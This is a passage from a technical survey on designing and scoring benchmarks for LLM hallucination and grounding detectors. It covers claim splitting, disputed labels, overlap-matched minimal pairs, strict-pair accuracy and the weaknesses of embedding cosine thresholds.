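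Taking the minimum sentence score worked less well than taking the mean on their benchmark of six summarisation datasets. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, was 72.1% with the mean and 68.8% with the minimum. Even the maximum, which ignores everything except the best-supported sentence, reached 69.1%. Noise is probably the reason, since the minimum depends on a single score and a detector sometimes gives a supported sentence a low one. If 5% of supported sentences get a low score, independently of each other, the minimum will wrongly flag about 40% of fully supported ten-sentence answers and 54% of fifteen-sentence ones. The minimum is therefore more likely to raise a false alarm on longer answers, where the mean is also more likely to miss an error.

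Whether the minimum or the mean works better also depends on the scoring model. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) reports the highest correlations from the minimum when MiniCheck or Llama-3.1-8B does the scoring, but from the mean when GPT-4o does. With MiniCheck, the advantage came largely from one dataset of scientific papers. The mean is a bad choice for a test that inserts one unsupported sentence into a long answer, because it depends on the answer's length as well as on how the detector scores that sentence. Reporting the inserted sentence's own score removes the effect of length and the need to choose between the minimum and the mean.

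*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) introduces HallDetect, which scores each claim by taking its highest entailment probability from any part of the evidence and subtracting its highest contradiction probability. HallDetect flags the whole answer if any score is zero or less. Otherwise, it combines the scores with a geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low values than an ordinary mean. This rule is stricter about contradictions than about additions. A claim that the evidence doesn't mention tends to score close to zero, and if the score is slightly positive, it only lowers the mean. With nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the geometric mean is 0.758, and the answer passes at the paper's cut-off of 0.5.

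### What splitting an answer repairs and breaks

Dilution can occur within a single sentence. "Acme acquired Birch in 2019 for $40 million after Birch lost its largest client" has an overlap of 10/13, or 0.77, although the price is invented. The invented claim alone, "Acme paid $40 million for Birch", has an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. If a detector returns only one score for the long sentence, taking the minimum score cannot isolate the invented price.

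Many systems therefore split answers into atomic claims before checking them. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a fact that cannot be divided further without losing meaning. The claim must also be verifiable, stay consistent with the original and make sense without the surrounding text. How far to divide a sentence is partly a matter of judgment. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims.

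Oukelmoun and colleagues compared hallucination detection with and without splitting on QAGS, a set of human-labeled news summaries. For every 100 hallucinated summaries, an entailment model applied to whole summaries caught 52 and wrongly flagged about 10 faithful ones. HallDetect, which splits the summaries first, caught 96 to 100 but wrongly flagged 53 to 72 faithful ones, depending on which language model did the splitting. These counts are calculated from the paper's precision and recall. HallDetect also divides the source into chunks of several sizes and combines the scores differently, so splitting may not explain the whole difference.

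Splitting a claim can also remove the error being tested. "Acme acquired Birch because Birch lost its largest client" becomes "Acme acquired Birch" and "Birch lost its largest client", both of which are grounded. Even a perfect detector will accept the claim if it checks only those two pieces. MontageLie shows this on a larger scale. GPT-4o-mini had an average AUROC of 0.64 when it read the whole story. FactScore, which splits a text into atomic facts, scored 0.50 with the same model, no better than guessing. Three methods that check sentence by sentence scored between 0.52 and 0.57. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so newer models may well score higher on the whole story, but they would face the same problem if they saw only isolated facts. One solution is to check the connection as a separate claim. Zheng and colleagues check the order of events as well as the individual facts, and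 report an improvement of more than 8% over existing methods that split the text.

Smaller losses occur when the splitter rewrites or cuts a sentence badly. Oukelmoun and colleagues had the most difficulty with pronouns, because a claim about "he" can appear to contradict the source once it is separated from the name. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which the splitter leaves a compound statement whole and the checker accepts it on partial evidence. Researchers examined 120 splits by hand for *VetScore* (2026), a checker of veterinary answers, and found problems in 11, including five slight changes of meaning. Correcting the flawed splits changed their scores by only 0.07 on average. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but less so for a test of dropped qualifiers, because the errors being tested are themselves slight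 changes of meaning.

Splitting claims doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that it barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), dividing numerical claims into sub-questions lowered performance, mainly because some of the questions led the model to side issues. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Splitting helped when each small claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict, but could do harm when the evidence was coarse or the verdicts were noisy.

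### When people disagree about support

Anyone would call an invented price unsupported, but people could disagree about many other additions. Three examples based on the Acme evidence show why.

- "Acme acquired Birch before the COVID-19 pandemic" follows if the reader knows when the pandemic began. This is common knowledge, but the evidence doesn't contain it.
- "Birch had more than one client" follows from the word "largest". It is a harmless inference that the evidence never spells out.
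- "Acme acquired Birch in 2019 for $40 million" is partly supported, and a test with two labels has to put it on one side or the other.

Under a strict rule, a claim is supported only if the evidence states it. Bergeron and colleagues, for example, define a grounded claim as one fully supported by information explicitly present in the document. The rule suits a lawyer or doctor who wants to trace each statement to a source, and annotators don't have to decide how much outside knowledge counts as common. Taken literally, however, it excludes all three examples and much ordinary paraphrase.

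A lenient rule accepts claims that a sensible reader would infer from the evidence. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, GPT-4o-mini counts a restaurant review praising shrimp "you could really sink your teeth into" as evidence that the shrimp was fresh, which matches the official label. Most people would probably accept that inference. But a lenient rule gives annotators more to disagree about, and a plausible invention can be mistaken for an inference.

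The choice of rule can change the same detector's measured error rates. In a set of 100 claims, for example, 60 might be clearly grounded, 30 clearly ungrounded and 10 disputed. Two detectors might judge all the clear cases correctly and differ only on the disputed ones.

| Detector | Errors under strict labels | Errors under lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts disputed claims | misses 10 of 40 ungrounded claims (25%) | none |
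| Rejects disputed claims | none | flags 10 of 70 grounded claims (14%) |

Rao and Callison-Burch found the second kind of error in their one-billion-parameter verifier. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, 41.4% of its mistakes came from requiring explicit evidence for every component of a claim. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes.

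Disputed labels are common enough to affect comparisons between detectors. Seo and colleagues ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They inspected the 344 examples in which a model disagreed with the official label and three LLM judges found no fault in its reasoning. They classed 159 (9.1% of the full set) as ambiguous and 117 (6.7%) as mislabelled. Some of the ambiguous cases depended on background knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" means Manchester United, and others on rounding, such as whether 1000.3 supports 1000. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine detectors.

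Most of the changes were from unsupported to supported. In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the examples started as 47 supported and 47 unsupported claims and ended as 62 supported and 21 unsupported, with 12 set aside as ambiguous. The original annotators may have applied a stricter rule than Seo and colleagues did. The procedure is also biased towards the models' judgements, because the researchers only inspected labels that a model had disputed.

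Adding a third label, as Rao and Callison-Burch recommend, would help with partial support, but papers define "partial support" in incompatible ways. Rao and Callison-Burch mean a claim that goes beyond its evidence. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), a "partially supported" answer is one that omits some of the reference answer, even if everything in it is correct. Such an omission isn't a grounding error. The annotation guide for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, is clearer. Its label "not enough evidence" covers any claim with an aspect that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, so the claim with the invented $40 million would get that label. The guide says many fact-checking agencies mark a claim as refuted merely because no supporting evidence exists, and it tells annotators not to do this.

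The designer of a diagnostic test can avoid most of these disputes by choosing additions that fail under both rules, such as invented prices and motives. Disputed additions are still worth testing, but in a separate set with its own scores, similar to Seo and colleagues' collection of ambiguous examples.

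## Designing the test and scoring it

A fair test needs grounded claims as well as hard negatives, because otherwise a detector that rejects everything gets a perfect score. The result then depends on which grounded claims the designer adds. Copies from the evidence have the same high word overlap with it as reversals, so a test with only those two kinds doesn't measure whether the detector recognises support in different words. Paraphrases have much lower overlap than reversals, so if they are the only grounded claims tested against reversals, a detector could do well just by preferring claims that share few words with the evidence.

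### Crossing overlap with support

The designer can avoid both problems with a crossed, or factorial, design, which varies overlap and support independently. The claims about the Acme evidence ("Acme acquired Birch in 2019 after Birch lost its largest client") fill the design's four cells.

| | High overlap (1.0) | Low overlap (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Copy: Acme acquired Birch in 2019 | Paraphrase: A takeover followed the departure of one firm's main customer |
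| Unsupported | Reversal: Birch acquired Acme in 2019 | Unrelated: Regulators blocked a rival bid |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen grounded claim scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrounded one, with a tie counting as half. If a detector's score is just the overlap, its AUROC depends entirely on which cells the test includes.

| Grounded claims | Ungrounded claims | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
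| Copy | Unrelated | 1.0 |
| Copy | Reversal | 0.5 |
| Paraphrase | Reversal | 0.0 |
| Copy and paraphrase | Reversal and unrelated | 0.5 |

The last row pools four comparisons. The copy ranks above the unrelated claim, the paraphrase ranks below the reversal, and the other two comparisons are ties, so the AUROC is (1 + 0 + ½ + ½) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

The score of 0.0 reflects the unmatched overlap in the test pairs as well as the detector's insensitivity to meaning. A detector whose output is unrelated to whether the evidence supports a claim should score 0.5, the same as guessing. This one scores 0.0 because the test pairs a grounded claim that has low overlap with an ungrounded claim that has high overlap, which leads the detector to get every comparison backwards.

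Even a detector that responds to meaning can have an AUROC of 0.0 when the paraphrase is compared with the reversal. For example, it might give the copy 0.95, the reversal 0.75, the paraphrase 0.45 and the unrelated claim 0.05. It ranks the supported claim above the unsupported one at each level of overlap, so its AUROC is 1.0 for both high-overlap and low-overlap claims. But it also ranks the reversal above the paraphrase, so its AUROC is 0.0 for that pair and 0.75 for all four claims pooled. Stratified AUROC, the average of the AUROCs calculated separately at each level of overlap, is 1.0 for this detector and 0.5 for the one that only measures overlap.

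The unrelated claim is a poor choice for its cell because a detector can reject it on topic alone. A better choice is "The firm whose main customer departed took over a competitor". It also has an overlap of 0, but it describes the same events and reverses who acquired whom. The low-overlap claims then test the same relation as the high-overlap ones.

### Similarity thresholds in a crossed experiment

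Frias used a crossed design to examine software checks that compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and apply a fixed cut-off. Developers use these checks to decide, for example, whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning or whether a stored answer can be reused. The checks test whether two texts agree, not whether a claim is grounded in evidence, but embedding-based hallucination detectors rely on the same kind of score.

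One task in the experiment was to decide whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other was to decide whether a constraint had survived a rewrite. Each task had ten original sentences, each paired with four variants, for a total of 80 pairs. Two of the variants kept the original's decision and two reversed it, with one of each two worded closely to the original and the other worded differently. Frias generated the variants without running any of the embedding models, so that their scores could not influence the choice of sentences, and then scored the pairs with nine configurations of seven models. An earlier, hand-written set had failed a design check because two kinds of pair that were supposed to have equal overlap averaged 0.721 and 0.520.

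Frias first compared reversals worded much like the original with restatements worded quite differently, because people tend to write them that way. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and no higher than 0.040 in the others. When Frias held word overlap constant, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815. An evaluator who ran only the first comparison would have concluded that every model mistook reversals for restatements and vice versa.

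The same mistake affected a measure of how far each rewrite moved the embedding. When overlap was not matched, reversing a sentence's meaning moved the embedding less than faithfully restating it in all 180 cases (nine configurations and 20 originals), by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When overlap was matched, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias admits to having briefly treated the 180 cases as a headline finding, even though the study was meant to expose this error. The 29 comparisons are weaker evidence than 29 independent results would be, because all 36 reuse the same 20 originals and some configurations are variants of one model.

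The crossed design also shows how strongly the scores respond to wording. When Frias held the decision constant and compared close with distant wording, every configuration had an AUROC of at least 0.975. This comparison was easy because the gap in overlap was deliberately large, but the result confirms that the models and the test were working, so noise alone does not explain the weaker results for meaning.

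Good ranking within each level of overlap did not produce a single cut-off that worked well for both levels. The best cut-off for close-worded pairs differed from the best for distant-worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56 on the cosine scale. Using a single cut-off for both lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. Frias also tried five cut-offs taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Across 90 combinations of cut-off, configuration and task, balanced accuracy had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700.

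Frias audited a check in a working product and found that it passed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, as well as all 15 faithful ones. The check flagged only text with a cosine similarity below 0.60, and the lowest score among the 56 altered rewrites was 0.832.

Adjusting the cut-off for word overlap did not solve the problem, although Frias had predicted that it would. This method scored 0.750 on sentences from the original project but 0.533, close to chance, on sentences written in a separate session. The relationship between wording and meaning had changed with the author. Replacing the embedding model or substituting an entailment model also failed. The entailment model's AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.533 on the separately written sentences.

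Frias concludes that cosine thresholds measure wording and that nobody should rely on any cosine threshold alone to decide whether two texts agree. Embeddings can still help, since the two best models separated reversals from paraphrases of equal overlap with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. The study used only ten pairs per cell, one annotator and sentences that one language model generated in a single style, so the exact figures may not hold for other texts. The effect of unmatched overlap is better established, because the same sentences and models gave opposite results with and without matched overlap.

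### Ranking pairs and making decisions

Four scores are useful for a test made of minimal pairs, and the same detector can look very different depending on which one is used. Let the test have *n* pairs, where pair *i* contains a grounded claim *gᵢ* and an ungrounded claim *uᵢ*. The detector's score is *s*, with higher values meaning better support, and *t* is the threshold for accepting a claim. I(x) is 1 if x is true and 0 otherwise.

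pair consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ I(s(gᵢ) > s(uᵢ))

AUROC = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (I(s(gᵢ) > s(uⱼ)) + ½ I(s(gᵢ) = s(uⱼ)))

accuracy = (1/2n) Σᵢ (I(s(gᵢ) ≥ t) + I(s(uᵢ) < t))

strict-pair accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ I(s(gᵢ) ≥ t) × I(s(uᵢ) < t)

Pair consistency is the share of pairs in which the grounded claim scores higher than its ungrounded partner. AUROC makes the same comparison between each grounded claim and every ungrounded claim in the test. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at a fixed threshold, and strict-pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which both decisions are correct.

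Suppose a detector gives these scores to pairs drawn from four documents.

| Document | Grounded claim | Ungrounded claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The detector scores the grounded claim above the ungrounded one in every pair, so its pair consistency is 100%. Its AUROC is only 0.625, because the grounded claim scores higher in 10 of the 16 possible comparisons between a grounded and an ungrounded claim. No threshold gives an accuracy above 5/8. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, the detector accepts the ungrounded claim from document A and rejects the grounded claims from C and D. Only document B's claims are both classified correctly at that threshold, so strict-pair accuracy is 25%.

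When a detector ranks every pair correctly but the pairs' score ranges don't overlap, adding more such pairs lowers its AUROC, best possible accuracy and best strict-pair accuracy. A single threshold can separate at most one of the *n* pairs, so the best strict-pair accuracy is 1/n. The AUROC and the best possible accuracy are both (n + 1)/2n. A detector that ranks all 100 of 100 such pairs correctly would have an AUROC of 0.505, a best accuracy of 50.5% and a best strict-pair accuracy of 1%.

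This can happen when the score depends heavily on something that both claims in a pair share, such as the topic or the length of the document. Comparing the two claims cancels that influence, but a deployed detector judges one claim at a time. Real scores can show a milder version of the problem. On BUMP, a set of human-edited summaries, Ma and colleagues found that the metric that ranked pairs best got 91.9% of them right but had an AUROC of only 0.601.

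Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, found a larger gap in models that judge which of two accounts matches a video. They made pairs of videos with identical first and last frames but different events in between, so each account matched only one video. When they read Qwen3-VL-32B's verdict directly from its answer scores, its preference moved in the right direction between the two videos 72.5% of the time. But it chose correctly for both videos only 9.2% of the time, because it usually gave the same answer to both. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it got every pair right. A low score can therefore reflect how the evaluator obtains the answer, as well as the model's abilities.

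Text tests can use the same arrangement. One document would report that Acme acquired Birch, and an otherwise identical document would report that Birch acquired Acme. Each claim would then be grounded in one document and ungrounded in the other, so a detector that ignored the documents could never judge a claim correctly against both.

### What strict-pair accuracy adds

Strict-pair accuracy is useful because a detector cannot get a good score by favouring one answer. If it accepts every claim in a balanced test, its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its strict-pair accuracy is 0%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

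*OmniHalluc-L* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main score for a test of models that process both video and sound. The test has 1,800 pairs of claims about 638 long videos. The false claim in each pair uses real speech and events from the video but attaches them to the wrong speaker, scene or moment, much as a relation inversion rearranges the contents of a document. The model judges each claim separately and isn't told that the claims come in pairs. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got both claims right in 32.1% of pairs, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct in 41.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%.

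Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used the same measure earlier, calling it contrast consistency, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked researchers to make small edits to existing test examples, usually ones that changed the correct answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. Across ten datasets, models did consistently worse on the edited examples. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions, and it got both right in 77.8% of cases. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that passing a contrast set doesn't prove a model would handle other edits, because no set covers every possible change.

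A strict-pair score is hard to interpret without the ordinary accuracy beside it. Johnson and Marasović (2023) show in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* that if accuracy is α, strict-pair accuracy must lie between 2α − 1 (or 0, if α is below one half) and α. An accuracy of 75% therefore allows a strict-pair accuracy anywhere from 50%, when every mistake falls in a different pair, to 75%, when mistakes always fall two to a pair. Conversely, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's strict-pair score of 32.1% is compatible with an accuracy of up to 66%, so the model did not necessarily misjudge two thirds of the claims.

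To see where a result falls within these limits, Johnson and Marasović compare it with a model that has the same number of correct answers scattered at random. With *a* correct answers among *n* pairs, the chance of getting both members right in exactly *c* pairs is

P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) ÷ C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. Adding these probabilities for every value up to the observed *c* gives the relative consistency. A value near 0 means that the model solved far fewer pairs than its accuracy would predict.

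They applied relative consistency to results from Gardner and colleagues. A grammatical parser and a reading-comprehension model had almost the same strict-pair accuracy, 17.3% and 17.6%. If correct answers were scattered at random, the parser's overall accuracy of 55.3% would give a strict-pair accuracy of about 30%, and the reading model's 40.1% would give about 16%. The parser's relative consistency was close to 0, while the reading model's was 97.8%. The parser preferred one grammatical reading and kept it after the edit. In a grounding test, a detector that almost always gave a reversal the same verdict as the original would show the same pattern. The calculation assumes that all examples are equally difficult, which is rarely true, so relative consistency is better for spotting such patterns than for ranking detectors.

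None of these scores shows how reliable a detector's flags will be when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of ungrounded claims and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones. In a balanced test of 1,000 claims, it raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims are ungrounded, it raises 80 correct flags and 90 false ones, so only 47% of its flags are correct.

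*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports such a drop for a probe on the hidden states of a model that reads another model's answer. The probe's overall AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.763 at a threshold of 0.5, but fell to about 0.40 for two generators that hallucinated only about 10% of the time. Some of that drop occurs simply because hallucinations are rarer. In the example above, F1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.59 with the same detector.

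### Writing and filtering the claims

The designer starts with documents like those the detector will check in use and a list of the errors to test. Each document needs a copy, a paraphrase, a high-overlap error and a low-overlap error. Rules can produce copies and many reversals, while a language model is better for paraphrases and reworded errors.

Gardner and colleagues preferred to have experts write the edits. They argued that a program usually can't change an example's correct answer reliably unless it can already do the task. For most of their datasets, experts needed one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000. Language models have improved since 2020 and can now draft the edits, but many of their drafts are invalid, as they were for ReFACT.

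Gardner and colleagues advise against keeping only the claims that fool an existing detector, because the test would then reflect that detector's weaknesses. They accept trying a model on a handful of examples to decide which kinds of edit are worth the effort, as long as this stays separate from writing the test.

Next, the designer calculates the overlap of every claim and discards those that don't match, so that grounded and ungrounded claims have a similar average and spread at each level of overlap. Swaps are easy to match because they reuse the same words. Additions are harder because the new detail lowers the overlap. To match "Acme acquired Birch in 2019 for $40 million", the designer could use "Acme bought Birch after Birch lost a top client", which is grounded and has the same overlap of 5/8. These two claims aren't a minimal pair, so a test of additions also needs a minimal pair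 to show the effect of adding the price. The matched claim shows whether the detector is reacting only to the lower overlap.

This filtering must keep the grounded paraphrases. If a designer discards them to keep overlap high throughout, the test will reward detectors that flag anything not copied from the evidence. The false positive rate on paraphrases (the share that the detector wrongly flags) should appear beside the results for hard negatives, because a stricter threshold can catch more reversals simply by flagging more of everything.

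### Checking the labels

People should check every claim against the evidence, including the grounded ones. Dong and colleagues count a pair as valid only if the source supports the true claim, the false claim is plausible but wrong because of the changed relation, and the two claims do not differ in any other way. For a grounding test, the false claim only has to be unsupported by the source.

Weng and Huang give a good example of such a check. In addition to constructing videos, they took 400 natural videos and wrote three statements about each, one true and two false. Two annotators independently judged all 1,200 statements against the full videos. They saw the statements in shuffled order, under neutral names and without any model's answers. They agreed on 98.2% of the statements. For each type of false statement, both annotators confirmed the true and false labels for 383 of the 400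 videos. Weng and Huang then repeated their main comparisons on the validated videos and got the same results.

The annotators also checked whether the evidence against each false statement was visible in the frames each model received. It was visible for 90–92% of statements. The same check is worthwhile with text, because a system may shorten a long document or retrieve only part of it. A claim supported by the full document is ungrounded if the detector never receives the supporting passage.

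Existing benchmarks contain enough labelling mistakes to justify this work. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) examined 101 summaries from AggreFact, a benchmark of news summaries, that were labelled consistent with their articles but that GPT-4 judged inconsistent. An annotator found that GPT-4 had identified a real error in 80 of them, so at least 6% of the benchmark's labels were wrong. The true figure could be higher because this check covered only one kind of disagreement.

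Wrong labels affect strict-pair accuracy especially badly, because one wrong label is enough to spoil a pair. If 6% of labels were wrong at random, a perfect detector would score 94% on accuracy but only 0.94², or about 88%, on strict-pair accuracy. Seo and colleagues found that wrong or ambiguous labels can also change the ranking of detectors with similar scores.

### Reporting the results

A single average can hide large differences between kinds of error. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* tested detectors on 25 examples of each of five kinds of edit from FactCC's synthetic data. DAE, a checker that judges grammatical links one at a time, caught 36% of the errors overall, but 52% of the number swaps, 44% of the entity swaps and 12% of the date swaps.

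With only 25 examples per edit type, some of these differences may be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated here with Wilson's method for proportions, are about 33–70% for number swaps, 27–63% for entity swaps and 4–30% for date swaps. DAE therefore seems worse at date swaps than at number swaps, but there are too few examples to tell whether it differs between number swaps and entity swaps. If a detector catches half of the edits of one type, about 100 examples give a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way, and about 400 give a margin of 5. Recording the type of each edit when writing it, as Gardner and colleagues recommend, is more reliable than sorting the failures afterwards.

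Claims from the same document are not independent, so counting each as a separate observation makes results look more certain than they are. In Frias's unmatched comparison, the probability of such a perfect separation arising by chance was about 0.00001 when treating 20 rewrites as independent, but about 0.002 after accounting for the ten originals behind them. The usual remedy is to bootstrap by document, which means repeatedly sampling documents with replacement, keeping each document's claims together, and recalculating the score. Dong and colleagues use this method but resample videos instead of documents.

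The choice of errors can also determine which detector looks best. Weng and Huang used two kinds of false statement on their natural videos. One denied that an event had happened, and the other changed a detail of the event. The model that was most accurate on denials was 8.9 percentage points less accurate on changed details than the best model on those. The models that generated answers mostly got details wrong, so choosing by accuracy on denials would have picked the wrong detector.

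The threshold should come from a separate set of documents, preferably by different authors, since Frias's repair worked only on sentences from the project that produced it. The report should also include the score of a detector that only counts shared words, so that readers can tell how much of the tested detector's score was difficult to achieve. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes this comparison in a study of assistants that fill in the settings of software tools from a conversation. Of the values that the assistants made up, 51.1% appeared in the conversation, compared with 73.2% of the grounded ones. Simple word matching had an AUROC of 0.670, and the paper's detector had 0.966.

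## Embedding similarity under the test

An embedding detector's main advantage over lexical overlap is that it can accept a paraphrase that shares no words with the evidence, because it compares vectors instead of counting words. But a false claim can concern the same companies, events and dates as the evidence, and the detector is useful against such claims only if it scores them clearly lower than grounded paraphrases.

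### From an answer to a score

A typical detector scores an answer in four steps, using a neural network called an encoder to produce the vectors.

1. Split the answer and the retrieved passages into sentences, and run each sentence through the encoder. Common encoders produce vectors of 384 or 768 numbers.
2. Calculate the cosine between each answer sentence *a* and each evidence sentence *c*. The formula is cos(a, c) = (a · c) ÷ (|a| |c|), which gives 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
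3. Keep the highest cosine for each answer sentence.
4. Flag the sentence if that value is below a threshold.

To score a whole answer, *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) averages the highest cosines of its *k* sentences:

groundedness = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, cⱼ)

This average can hide one bad sentence in a long answer. Taking the maximum in step 3 is reasonable because one sentence of evidence is often enough to support a claim, but the score then depends only on the closest match. If the evidence reads "Acme agreed to acquire Cedar in 2021. Regulators blocked the deal," the claim "Acme acquired Cedar in 2021" will probably match the first sentence closely, and the second will have no effect on the score.

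In an invented example of how a reversal can pass, each vector has three numbers. They represent, in order, the companies, the topic of takeovers, and who bought whom.

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | (10, 10, 1) | 1 |
| Reversal | (10, 10, −1) | 0.990 |
| Paraphrase | (8, 11, 1) | 0.988 |

The reversal changes the sign of the third number, but that number is too small to move the cosine much. The paraphrase names the right buyer but scores slightly lower because its other numbers differ a little, so no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the reversal. Real vectors don't have one labelled number per idea, but the same thing happens if the encoder gives topic much more weight than direction.

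### Why training favours topic

Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, explains that developers train modern sentence encoders by contrast. The encoder learns to place matched texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, close together and to spread unrelated texts apart. A common training loss for a text *a* with matching text *p* is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, p)/T) ÷ Σₓ exp(cos(a, x)/T) ]

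where the sum covers *p* and all the non-matching texts in the batch, and *T* is a constant. Suppose that *T* is 0.05, the matching text has a cosine of 0.8, and 1,000 unrelated texts each have a cosine of 0.1. The loss is then about 0.0008, so the encoder has almost nothing left to learn from this batch. Adding a single reversal with a cosine of 0.9 as a non-matching text would raise the loss to about 2.1. Without the reversal in the batch, nothing in the loss depends directly on where the encoder places it.

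An encoder may still learn something about relations from other examples. In Frias's comparison at matched word overlap, embeddings retained some information about whether a sentence had been reversed. Developers can also deliberately add reversed or negated sentences to the training data. The formula explains only why ordinary training does little to make an encoder separate a reversal from its source.

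### Catching 95% of hallucinations

*The Semantic Illusion*, by the independent researcher Debu Sinha, measures how many grounded answers a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of hallucinations. The detector averages three scores, which are higher when an answer looks less well supported.

- The embedding score is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the answer and the closest sentence of the evidence.
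- The entailment score is one minus the probability, according to an entailment model, that the evidence entails the answer.
- The lexical score is the share of the answer's content words that have little overlap with the evidence.

Sinha sets the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed catch rate. The evaluator scores a set of known hallucinations and sorts the scores. For HaluEval, a benchmark of machine-written answers, this set had 629 hallucinations, so the threshold is about the 31st lowest score. The detector flags any answer that scores at or above the threshold.

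The guarantee comes from counting the places where a new score could fall among the 629 calibration scores. There are 630, including below the lowest score and above the highest. If the new hallucination comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to fall in each place. Since 31 of the places lie below the cut-off, the chance of missing the hallucination is 31/630, or 4.9%. In the HaluEval test, the detector caught 94.5% of hallucinations, close to the target.

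This guarantee doesn't limit false positives. Suppose nine in ten hallucinations score above 0.6, but the rest score below 0.1, lower than almost every grounded answer. Catching 95% of hallucinations then requires a cut-off below 0.1, so the detector flags nearly every answer. The few hallucinations that look best supported therefore determine how many grounded answers it flags.

The first version of the paper gives false positive rates for four datasets.

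| Dataset | Hallucinated answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | correct answers replaced by answers from other documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | wrong answers written by ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | errors that human annotators found in answers from several models | 88% |
| WikiBio | errors in biographies written by GPT-3 | 50% |

A revised version, posted a day later, gives rates only for the first two datasets and shows overlapping score distributions for RAGTruth instead. It also reports the three scores separately on HaluEval. The embedding score had an AUROC of 0.72, the entailment score 0.81 and the lexical score 0.65, but each wrongly flagged 100% of grounded answers at the 95% target. Learning the best weights for the three raised the AUROC to 0.83 without improving the false positive rate.

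The entailment scores had a fairly good AUROC despite their bad false positive rate because grounded answers usually scored higher than hallucinated ones. The mean entailment probability was 0.933 for grounded answers and 0.415 for hallucinated ones. But some hallucinations had probabilities close to 1, so catching 95% of the hallucinations meant flagging every answer below about 0.999, which included almost all the grounded answers.

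### How far the argument holds

The 0% on Natural Questions is little evidence of how the detector handles hard negatives. An answer taken from another document is likely to be about something else, so the detector can reject it on topic alone, as it can with the unrelated claim in the crossed design.

A language model wrote the HaluEval answers on request, although Sinha calls them "real hallucinations". Marin, who also uses HaluEval, describes them as adversarially generated and warns that errors in ordinary use may look different. Like FactCC's rule-made errors, the HaluEval answers can still serve as a diagnostic test, but they can't be used to estimate how often the detector would fail in ordinary use.

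RAGTruth is better evidence on that point because its errors arose while models were answering and summarising normally. The 88% rate comes from 57 false flags on only 65 grounded answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 95%. Even a 77% rate would make the detector useless at this threshold. The WikiBio figure is much less certain because about 92% of the dataset is hallucinated, leaving few grounded answers to estimate a false positive rate from.

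The paper also claims that the score's direction is reversed on WikiBio, but in its own results hallucinated answers have the higher mean score on both WikiBio and HaluEval. The smaller false positive rate on WikiBio therefore doesn't show a reversal.

The abstract contrasts the embedding methods with GPT-4 as a judge, which wrongly flagged only 7% of grounded HaluEval answers. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. More importantly, the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations, while the embedding methods had to catch 95%. The judge answered only "faithful" or "hallucination", so there was no score threshold to adjust to make it catch more.

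The first version estimates that the embedding methods would have a false positive rate of about 78% at the judge's catch rate of 67%. Comparing 78% with the judge's 7% is fairer than comparing 100% with 7%, and the judge's rate is still far lower. But the estimate contradicts the same version's conclusion that false positives stay above 90% on real hallucinations at every threshold.

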